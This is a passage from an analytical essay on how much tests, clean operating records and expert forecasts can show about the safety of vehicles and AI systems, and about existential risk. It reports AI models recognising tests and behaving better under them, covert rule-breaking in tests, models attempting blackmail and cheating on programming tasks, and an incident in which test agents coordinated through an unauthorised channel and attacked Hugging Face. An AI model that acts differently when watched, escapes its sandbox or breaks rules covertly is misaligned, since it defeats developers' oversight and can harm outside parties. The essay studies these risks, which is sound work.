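This works only if a complete absence of dangerous faults is plausible. It may be plausible for a simple monitor that brakes for obstacles in a mine or factory. Bishop and colleagues don't claim it for cars on public roads, where they assume only that the failure rate is probably very low. The horizon is then reliable for an early period of testing, but the small remaining risk accumulates over a longer period.

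The vehicles and the way people use them must also stay the same, or the company must show that any change does not increase the danger. For example, a summer without mishaps is poor evidence that the vehicles are safe on ice. A single mishap caused by a design fault would invalidate the calculation, because it assumes there are no such faults.

Another objection is ethical. If the vehicles have a fault, the company may learn of it only when somebody gets hurt, and other people on the road never agreed to take part in the experiment. It might be better to extend the operation only when the company understands more about why the vehicles are safe, rather than simply because nothing has gone wrong.

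### When a long clean record is bad news

All these calculations treat the tests as independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) reports that when assessors doubt this, their conservative confidence that the system meets its target rises at first as the number of failure-free tests grows, then peaks and falls towards zero.

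For example, suppose the target is at most one failure in 10,000 uses. System A fails at random, once in 100,000 uses on average, so it meets the target. System B fails once in 1,000 uses on average, but its failures come in such long runs that the tests in a series will probably all pass or all fail. The probability of a million tests without a failure is about 0.005% for system A and 99.9% for system B. The perfect record therefore favours system B, the worse system, by about 22,000 to 1. We would expect such a record if the tests kept repeating the same easy conditions.

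A run of tests without failures is also what we would expect from a system with no faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers a reactor protection system that an assessor is 70% confident has no faults. In this case, further tests without failures never reduce the assessor's confidence, although that confidence levels off below certainty.

AI developers often produce thousands of test questions from a few templates. A model that handles one version of a question safely will probably handle the others safely too, so 10,000 passes may amount to far fewer independent trials.

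### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Hardly anyone would claim that a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, might have no faults at all. It is easier to test than an aircraft in one respect, because developers can run many copies at once and query them around the clock. But the public queries it on a far larger scale. If a model does something dangerous once in a million queries, a test of 1,000 queries will miss it 99.9% of the time, yet it will happen about 1,000 times in a billion queries from the public.

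Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from a small test by estimating each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the behaviour in question. A model's answers to the same query vary, so a query that gets a safe answer once might get a dangerous one on the thousandth attempt. Even when the behaviour never appears in a test, these estimates can show how likely the worst queries were to produce it.

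The most dangerous queries in a large sample are usually worse than those in a small one, and Jones and colleagues found that the increase follows a regular pattern. If Q is the probability that the worst of n queries elicits the behaviour, then −log Q tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n is multiplied by ten. Suppose the worst of 100 queries produces the behaviour once in a million attempts, and the worst of 1,000 produces it once in 10,000. The pattern then predicts about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

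They tested the method on Claude models from Anthropic, where most of the team worked, using requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used the results of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some misses were large, and the average error was about a factor of 50. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

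Another experiment used multiple-choice questions about seeking power, resisting shutdown and copying data to an outside computer. Jones and colleagues gave the model instructions for different jobs and used a small test to forecast the highest probability of the bad answer under any of the instructions. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error rose to 14 points when no instructions in the small test had made the bad answer more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. A model's answers to such questions may also differ from what it does when it is free to act.

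Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only for samples up to 1,000 times larger than the test. A forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion extrapolates 1,000 times further than they checked, from the same ten points. They think the trend would continue, and it may, but they did not have the resources to check.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate how often a model gives rare harmful answers. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, collect harmful answers from it, and calculate how likely the original model would have been to give each one. If the unsafe version gives an answer 10% of the time and the original is 10 million times less likely to give it, the original would give it about once in 100 million attempts. This takes far fewer samples than waiting for the original to fail. But if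 the unsafe version never produces a certain kind of harmful answer, the method can't estimate how often the original would.

Developers can also search directly for the prompts that cause the worst behaviour. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search may find prompts so odd that nobody would type them, and may miss ordinary ones that do more harm.

### Different users and newer models

The forecasts in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* assume that test queries and real ones come from the same source. This may not hold, because real users find new uses for a model and attackers change their approach when one fails. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often 12 language models would consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and its estimates vary substantially with both the model and the mix of prompts. A model's estimated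 failure rate therefore applies to its use by a particular group of users.

Evidence from one setting can support conclusions about another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works through an example in which an automated vehicle moves to a place with fewer difficult situations. With 200 safe trials in the new place and none in the old, conservative confidence that the vehicle meets its target is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 safe trials from the old place raises it only to about 90%, after which it levels off because more trials there can't remove the doubt about whether the new place is different.

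Replacing the system raises a similar doubt. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes extensions of conservative Bayesian inference that apply evidence from an old version of a vehicle to a new one, if there is reason to think the new one is an improvement. Improvement is often a reasonable assumption when an engineer corrects a braking fault.

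Relying on the safety record of earlier versions is much less reasonable for a new AI model, because greater capability may itself make the model more dangerous. Suppose five successive models have all failed to break into a well-defended computer network. If they failed because they lacked the skill, their failures are no evidence about what a sixth model with that skill would do. Laplace's rule would give the sixth model a 6 in 7 chance of failing too, but the rule is for repeated trials of the same thing, and developers build each new model to be different.

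### When a system can tell that it is a test

An AI system might behave better because it is being tested, if it has learned to recognise tests and respond to them differently. A car would do this only if someone had programmed it to. Training might have taught the AI system to be careful in situations that resemble tests, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

A safety test can lose most of its value if the AI model detects that it is being tested. Suppose an unsafe model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it identifies as real and never in those it identifies as tests. If it detects none of 100 independent test scenarios, it has a 0.6% chance of passing them all, so a clean result is strong evidence of safety. If it detects 90 of them, the chance rises to 60%, and a clean result is very weak evidence. If it detects all 100, it is certain to pass.

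In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, worked with OpenAI to measure how often models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, in 26 kinds of test. Special training cut the rate for OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

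The researchers designed the tests to provoke covert actions, so the 13% and 0.4% figures don't estimate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. A model might even behave worse in a test than in real use, if it treats the test as a game in which nobody can get hurt. Either way, running more tests of the same kind won't help. Developers have to make the tests harder to distinguish from real use, or find evidence that doesn't depend on what the model believes about its situation.

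### A safety case and a broken assumption

No single test can show that a system is safe, so AI developers have borrowed the safety case from older industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument might be that an AI model lacks a dangerous skill, or that it has the skill but the safeguards around it are good enough. As with the collider, the conclusion can be no more certain than the assumptions behind it.

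One such assumption is that a model under test can't reach the outside world. This assumption failed in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

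The monitoring was too slow as well. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If a safety case had treated isolation and monitoring as separate barriers, both would have failed at the same time.

The agents shared information and plans through the message board, so they were not independent trials. If 1,200 independent agents had all behaved well, the 95% upper bound on the chance that a given agent would misbehave would be 0.25%, but 1,200 agents that coordinate may provide little more evidence than a few would. For the same reason, we can't infer from the 700 attackers that 58% of agents would attack a company if acting alone. METR thought that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored, so the incident is better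 evidence about the test's isolation than about how such agents behave in ordinary work.

OpenAI responded by tightening its sandboxing (the barriers that isolate software under test), network access and permissions. It also paused its largest planned training run of a certain type, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August. It restarted the run later that month. The new controls may well be better, but as with the software repairs Littlewood and Strigini discussed, the old record does not show that the new controls work.

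The incident happened before OpenAI released the model, so a safety case that begins at release would not have covered it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models released to outside users. It also covers some models used only internally, for risks that arise when a model bypasses human oversight.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was its first to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety rules. It began releasing the model two days later, with the most powerful hacking abilities restricted to a small group of testers. OpenAI could no longer argue that the model lacked the skill, so its case for release depends heavily on the restrictions holding. Tests can support that case, but a user could find a way round the restrictions next month that the tests didn't include.

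### Claims with an expiry date

Testing is still useful. A developer can reasonably claim that a particular version of a model, with particular safeguards and users, probably won't cause a certain kind of accident in the next month. The claim covers a short period compared with the record supporting it, and the developer can withdraw it when the model or its users change.

Real use can also extend the evidence. Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring elicitation probabilities after release and forecasting how much longer a model can run at low risk, which is similar to a confidence horizon. Monitoring partly solves the problem of unrepresentative tests, because the queries come from actual users. A written safety case also lets outsiders check the assumptions behind it. For example, if one assumption is that the agents under test cannot communicate, outsiders can look for ways they could.

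This works when accidents are small enough to learn from. The first mishap ends the confidence horizon, and the developer investigates, repairs the system and starts again. An existential catastrophe would leave nobody able to do that, so the acceptable risk would have to be far lower than 5%.

Suppose a developer is 92% sure that a system has no fault that could cause an existential catastrophe, and has run it for a year without one. If the acceptable risk is one in a million, the formula that Bishop and colleagues use justifies running the system for only another 17 minutes. To justify another full year, the developer would have to have been about 99.9996% sure before switching the system on.

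Those figures assume the worst prior compatible with what the developer knows. Someone with good reasons to exclude that prior could claim more, but those reasons would have to come from outside the test. At this level of risk, a safe year reduces the worst-case risk for the next year to about a quarter of the probability that the developer originally gave to a fault, so the developer needs nearly all of its confidence before the year begins.

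## Expert forecasts and tests agreed in advance

When tests and event-free records can't justify enough confidence, people turn to expert judgement. Normally we decide whose judgement to trust by checking past forecasts against what happened, but nobody has a record of correctly forecasting existential catastrophes.

### A forecast that nobody can score

Forecasting contests often use the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gave 70% to an event that happened scores 0.09, and lower scores are better. Over many questions, forecasters do best by reporting what they really believe.

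Scoring forecasts doesn't work for a single event that would leave nobody to score them. Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 and another gives 0.12%. If humanity survives and flourishes, the second forecaster scores better, but someone who had said 0% would have scored better still. The first forecaster gave survival an 80% chance and the second gave it 99.88%, a likelihood ratio of only 1.25, so even in 2100 we would have learned almost nothing about who had judged the risk better.

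*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) concludes that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because the forecasts take too long to check and good short-term substitutes are hard to find.

One substitute is reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say, on the theory that the best way to guess what other careful people will conclude is to work out the right answer. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept that this did as well as ordinary scoring when forecasters predicted the effects of Covid-19 policies. They doubt that it works for AI risk, where there is little evidence to lead careful people to the same answer. Forecasters might just repeat the medians from the last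 published tournament, in which case their estimates would converge without anyone learning more about the risk.

### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts on particular threats or "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts. They had incentives to be accurate and to persuade one another.

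The tournament's report lists 80 experts, which leaves 89 superforecasters. A later Forecasting Research Institute post lists 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. The report's figure is probably right, because its breakdown of the experts by field adds up to 80 (32 in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and 9 in climate).

The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Individual forecasts differed much more widely than the medians. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it so close to zero that Narayanan and Kapoor could not distinguish it from zero on the published graph.

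Forecasters also disagree about which hazards are worst. The superforecasters thought nuclear war about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction by 2100. Toby Ord estimated that engineered pandemics were about 30 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe of any kind over roughly a century.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly changed participants' minds. The researchers suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

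The first of these patterns can be reasonable, because someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable should make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and extreme ones for later. Overestimating other people's worry is harder to explain this way, but a person can misjudge their colleagues' opinions and still be right about AI.

The experts were not a random sample of their fields either. About 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Some participants later said they were tired by the time the two groups met, and that online comment threads were a poor place to settle complicated questions.

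Estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on how the question is worded. When FRI surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of a percentage lowered the estimates by about six orders of magnitude. The effect on experts and superforecasters was presumably smaller, because they are more used to small probabilities. But the median AI expert and the median superforecaster differed by only a factor of eight, so even a much weaker wording effect could be larger than the difference between them.

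### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public.

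But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. These rules were hard to beat because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This was weak evidence that the median beat the "no change" rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

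Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
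| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

These four results are not independent, because unexpectedly fast progress in language models would explain all of them. Multiplying their ratios as if they were independent would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1, but the real ratio is probably much closer to the 2 to 4 that each result gives separately. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

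The most accurate forecasters did not agree about the risks to 2100. FRI found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of long-term risk, and none was statistically significant. This doesn't show that either side was right. Two people whose estimates for 2100 differ a hundredfold could reasonably have given the same answer to nearly every question about 2024, so the test was never likely to distinguish between them.

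The surprise about AI progress also does not translate directly into a higher risk. In a later FRI study, both the people most worried about AI and the sceptics gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed mainly about what would happen afterwards.

### Looking for questions that would change minds

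In that later study, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for cruxes. In April and May 2023, they brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. They used adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and try to agree on what evidence would change their minds.

The sceptics' median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The researchers had recruited people who disagreed, so the size of the gap reflects how they chose participants. The finding is that the gap remained after eight weeks, during which the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because of how governments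 and the public had reacted to recent AI progress.

The two groups also disagreed about catastrophes short of extinction. The concerned group gave a median probability of 32% that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the sceptics gave a median of 1%.

The participants and researchers proposed about 250 cruxes. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration. The concerned group said that several years without one would make them less worried.

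Answering this question should narrow the gap between a typical pair, one from each side, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48. The 1.2-point reduction given in press accounts is correct, but it is an average over the possible answers. The actual answer could narrow the gap by more or widen it.

A question can be expected to narrow the gap between two sides only if they disagree about its likely answer, so we should expect a small average change if they mostly agree about the near future. Suppose a concerned person puts the risk at 20%, and would raise that to 30% if a certain event happens by 2030 and lower it to 10% if it doesn't. That person must think the event has a 50% chance. Suppose a sceptic stays near zero either way. If the sceptic also gives the event a 50% chance, both should expect the gap to remain 20 points on average. If the sceptic gives it only a 10% chance, the sceptic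 should expect the gap to shrink to 12 points, while the concerned person still expects 20.

Learning the answers to several cruxes might change participants' minds more than learning any one answer. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the researchers did not ask how the cruxes were related, so nobody knows how participants would respond to a combination of them. It also found that the most informative questions were mostly different for the two groups. The concerned group's were about alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that sought power in harmful ways. For both groups, another highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds.

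In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried another way of finding such questions. They asked experts to draw simplified Bayesian networks of questions, which at least makes people state how the questions are related.

The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% to a broader group of bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years, compared with 40% for the concerned group. These outcomes included human extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. Much of the disagreement about 2100 is therefore about timing, and even the sceptics' forecasts don't support a claim that AI will never cause a disaster.

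Most of the cruxes will not have answers until 2030. The attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is relevant to the question about METR, but escaping a test environment doesn't show that the agents could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. One tournament question due in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

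### Can a prediction of doom be refuted?

If people can't say what would count against a prediction of catastrophe, no amount of waiting will show that it was wrong. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this complaint about the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI far more capable than humans, built with methods like today's, would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing goals that nobody intended. Barnett and colleagues have a stake in this dispute, since they founded the AI company Mechanize and critics have told them that their work will destroy the world.

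Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI systems every day, often in situations that did not appear in training, and hardly ever catch one plotting against humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers trained these systems to sound friendly, so friendliness is very weak evidence about what the systems would do with more power. Barnett and colleagues compare this suspicion to thinking that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office, which is possible but implausible without specific evidence.

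The comparison works because we have long experience of colleagues and know that very few are poisoners. Nobody has similar experience of superhuman AI. If both theories predict friendly behaviour from today's systems, the disagreement is about the prior.

However, Yudkowsky and Soares can't treat the behaviour of current models as irrelevant, because they cite bad behaviour as support for their theory. Their examples include models that attempted blackmail in tests, cheated on programming tasks or fed users' delusions. Suppose their theory gave a 90% chance of seeing incidents like these by now, and a more optimistic theory gave 60%. Seeing them favours the pessimistic theory by 1.5 to 1, but not seeing them would have favoured the optimistic one by 4 to 1.

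Barnett and colleagues think the incidents support a third theory, that AI systems acquire human drives, because blackmail and cheating are typical human failings. That might be an argument against alien goals, but it is a weak argument for safety. One reader replied that a superhuman AI with ordinary human selfishness would also be dangerous.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a clear warning (*Will there be warning shots?*, 2025). They argue that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so any disaster we survive will probably involve a weaker system. Developers could then blame the person who misused it, or claim that a smarter AI would have prevented the harm. They add that danger doesn't have to grow in proportion to ability, and that an AI a tenth of the way to superhuman intelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet.

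They also doubt that people would respond to a warning. They recall that in about 2010, some people expected the world to take notice if an AI ever lied to its makers or tried to escape. Both have since happened in tests, to what they call "a collective shrug". Their other example is Covid-19. They argue that even the possibility that the pandemic began in a laboratory should have been enough to stop research that makes viruses more dangerous, but most of that research has continued.

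The main disagreement is over whether there will be a long period in which AI systems cause serious trouble but cannot yet defeat everybody. Barnett and colleagues expect one, and compare such systems to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. They argue that developers could correct the faults that appear during this period, as they have made successive language models more obedient. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a story about dragons, which seem tame while small and attack once grown. They argue that a long period of growth doesn't help if AI systems, like the dragons, behave differently when they can win.

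Both sides could claim that the July 2026 attack fits their expectations. Barnett and colleagues could point out that people survived it and OpenAI tightened its controls, while Yudkowsky and Soares could point out that the company soon went back to training more capable models.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a catastrophe could come without clear warning, a quiet decade would be weak evidence of safety. But then the case for near-certain doom has to rest mainly on their theory rather than on observation. Some people who worry about AI have still made testable predictions. The concerned participants in the 2023 study named results that would lower their estimates, and most of those results are due by 2030.

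### Bets and deadlines

A bet requires a clear date. In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in advance, since nobody can collect winnings after extinction. In return, Yudkowsky agreed to pay $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

The terms are weaker evidence of the two men's beliefs than they appear, because the break-even chance of doom depends on what Yudkowsky could earn on the $100. Without interest, the bet favours him if the chance of doom by 2030 is above 50%. If he could earn 2% a year above inflation, that threshold falls to about 35%. At 5.5%, the $100 would double by 2030 and he would break even with no chance of doom, as he would on an ordinary loan.

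If Caplan wins, the result will count against anyone who expected the world to end in the 2020s. A forecaster who put the chance of that at 50% will have given survival about half the probability given by one who put it near zero. But survival until 2030 will not be evidence against a theory that puts the danger in the 2040s.

A participant in a 2023 online discussion suggested a test tied to an event instead of a date. If humanity was still alive six months after an AI became able to write non-trivial papers in physics and mathematics, the participant would put the risk of doom below 1%. They reasoned that such an AI could do 50 years of research in a few months, including research on AI safety, so humanity would soon be either dead or safe.

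Another participant replied that surviving six months would rule out only the fastest kinds of catastrophe. Suppose the chance of doom is 30% beforehand. By Bayes' rule, six months of survival would reduce it to 1% only if nearly 98% of that risk fell within those six months. If only half of it did, the chance would fall to about 18%.

The participants also disagreed about when the six months should begin. Somebody mentioned a paper that an AI had apparently already written. The person who proposed the test replied that the AI had received too much help, and admitted that "non-trivial" was too subjective. AI systems have since begun to produce research mathematics, so people could now argue about whether the period has started or already ended. A useful test needs a judge, or a definition that both sides accept before they know the result.

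The discussion began with a request for a single experiment that would bring someone's estimate of the risk below 1%. One participant could think only of experiments that were not informative enough, were very dangerous, or had almost no chance of a reassuring result. The most convincing safety test for such a hazard may be to build the dangerous system and see whether it causes a catastrophe.

### Are the probabilities worth stating?

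Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should ignore estimates of existential risk from AI. They see three ways to justify a probability. Insurers use records of similar events, but animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are not similar enough to the loss of control over an AI. Astronomers can combine physics with records of small asteroid impacts to estimate the chance of a large one, but nobody has an equivalent theory of AI. The third way is personal judgement, which they regard as guesswork when there is so little evidence.

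They also argue that a track record can't reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Reliably telling which forecaster is better would take something like a trillion questions using the Brier score, or about 100 million using the logarithmic score, another common rule.

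But if both forecasters answer the same questions, luck affects their scores alike and the number falls to around 100,000. It falls much further if we look only at the small risks. Suppose a forecaster has given a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them has happened. By the rule of three, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the forecaster's figures are too high.

Exaggeration is therefore detectable. But few people have made hundreds of forecasts about small, unrelated risks, and someone who is good at those may still be bad at judging AI. Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger case on this second point.

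Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that we should trust superforecasters over AI experts, if we trust anyone, has held up less well. The two groups were about equally accurate on the first 38 questions, and the experts gave higher probabilities to the AI progress that occurred. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend forecasting AI milestones instead of extinction. These forecasts are more useful because people can check the results, but the tournament's forecasters underestimated progress on the milestones.

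Another critic, writing in 2026, calls probabilities of unprecedented catastrophes "non-canonical", meaning that reasonable scientific frameworks lead to different values and the available evidence can't make them converge. One theory might hold that AI systems deceive their makers until they can take over, and another that institutions keep them safe. If both predict everything we have seen so far equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the evidence favors neither. New evidence may even widen the disagreement, if one side sees a certain capability as a danger and the other sees it as a useful tool.

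Defenders reply that an event doesn't need a precedent to be predictable. Astronomers on a planet that had never suffered an impact could see a Moon-sized object approaching and know what would happen. The critic accepts this example because everyone agrees about the physics of impacts, but people disagree about the process by which AI would cause a catastrophe. More observations help only if the competing theories predict different observations.

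This explains well why the disagreement lasts, but it doesn't prove that it must. The ratio is exactly 1 only if the theories agree about everything observable before the catastrophe, and real people's theories don't agree that completely. The participants in the adversarial collaboration found questions whose answers would change their estimates, although usually not by much.

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly want to stop governments from imposing costly restrictions on AI on the basis of risk estimates that nobody can justify. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants the restrictions. That may be a sound rule for a liberal government, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. One reader pointed out that if the estimates are so unreliable, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. Someone who claims that AI will not cause a catastrophe has to justify a low probability,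 and they can't do that if they reject all the estimates.

In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the tournament's organisers, defends stating the numbers. He argues that people who debate policy on these risks already assume the risks are large enough to matter, and that a stated probability lets others see and challenge that assumption. I think this is right, as long as readers don't treat the median of these opinions as a measurement of the risk.

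A single probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is for a risk and, separately, how strong it is against. In the method it describes, the two need not add up to 100%. If support for a catastrophe is 5% and support for safety is 40%, the remaining 55% represents ignorance. Someone with much better evidence might give 5% to a catastrophe and 94% to safety. Only the second assessment is close to a claim that a catastrophe won't happen.

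The critic who calls these probabilities non-canonical proposes that rival camps agree in advance on events that must come before a catastrophe, and on whether each event should raise or lower everyone's estimate. For example, they might agree that an AI would first have to obtain $100 million of computing power illegally. The 2023 collaboration came close to trying this with its question about METR, since both sides said a positive finding would raise their estimates. That question was among the best that 22 people found in eight weeks, and it should close about a twentieth of the gap between the two sides' estimates.

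## Whether a safe period says anything about the years after it

If humanity reaches 2100 without an existential catastrophe, that record covers only the years up to 2100. Forecasting the centuries after that requires a model of how the hazard rate changes, and very different models may fit a safe century equally well.

The table compares three possible futures, each with a 1% risk in the first century.

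| Risk after the first century | Chance of surviving 1 century | Chance of surviving 10 centuries | Chance of surviving 100 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% a century | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| Halves every century | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Doubles every century | 99% | Below 0.01% | Practically zero |

If the risk of existential catastrophe is 1% in the first century and halves every century after that, the total risk over all future time is only about 2%. If it stays at 1% per century, a catastrophe is more likely than not within 100 centuries. A safe first century has a 99% probability in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and observing a safe century gives no evidence about which case is true.

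Further safe centuries would only slowly help distinguish a constant risk from a halving one. Someone who starts at even odds between the two would give the halving risk a probability of 52% after ten safe centuries and 73% after 100. Ten safe centuries would practically rule out the doubling risk, but if the risk were doubling, almost certainly nobody would survive long enough to get that evidence.

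### Low, falling and falling fast enough

In the favourable case, which Toby Ord calls existential security, the total risk over all future time stays small. A low annual risk is not enough to ensure this. A forum discussion, *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, considers a model in which the risk eventually settles at a fixed minimum. If that minimum is 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving another million years is less than 1 in 10⁴³.

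A falling rate may not be enough either. Suppose the risk is 1% in the first century, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on. The sum of these risks grows without limit, so a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. But the sum grows so slowly that the chance of surviving a million centuries is still about 87%. That might be enough security for practical purposes, even though the claim that a catastrophe will never happen would be false.

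### The time of perils

Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six. If the risk stayed that high, humanity would probably not last a thousand years. People who accept such estimates but still hope for a long future usually believe we are living in a time of perils, a period of high risk that will give way to a much safer one if we survive it. The idea is often attributed to Carl Sagan, who thought humanity's power had grown faster than its wisdom.

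Thorstad argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), and again in *High risk, low reward*, that this belief has little support. His example of pessimism is a risk of 20% a century. At that rate, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving a dangerous period of two centuries, an 11% chance if it lasts ten, and about a 1 in 70,000 chance if it lasts 50. The period therefore has to be short, and the risk afterwards has to be very low.

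How long the danger lasts also matters greatly to anyone deciding how hard to work on reducing the risk. Suppose people could cut this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. Thorstad calculates that this is worth 16 extra centuries of human life if the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1% a century. If the danger instead lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century.

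Those who think the risk is high now usually argue that new technology has given people unprecedented power to destroy. Future technology will probably be even more powerful, so the same argument suggests that the risk will rise. Anyone who expects the risk to fall has to explain how people will learn to control these dangers.

Ord hopes that humanity will mature and develop virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that a government much more patient than its voters would probably lose their support. As for unity, he estimates that a country with 5% of the world's population would have 20 times as many people to protect if it joined a world government, so it should care about existential risk at most 20 times as much. By comparison, a fall in risk from 20% to 0.01% a century is a 2,000-fold reduction.

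The estimate is useful, but it measures only how much governments would care. Unity might also remove some dangers directly, since a nuclear war requires at least two sides.

Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes at only 1 in 10,000 a century, less than a thousandth of his estimate for all causes. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would be safe from a hostile AI or an engineered pathogen that had already overwhelmed Earth. Settlements many light years apart might have years of warning, but it will be millennia before anyone lives in them.

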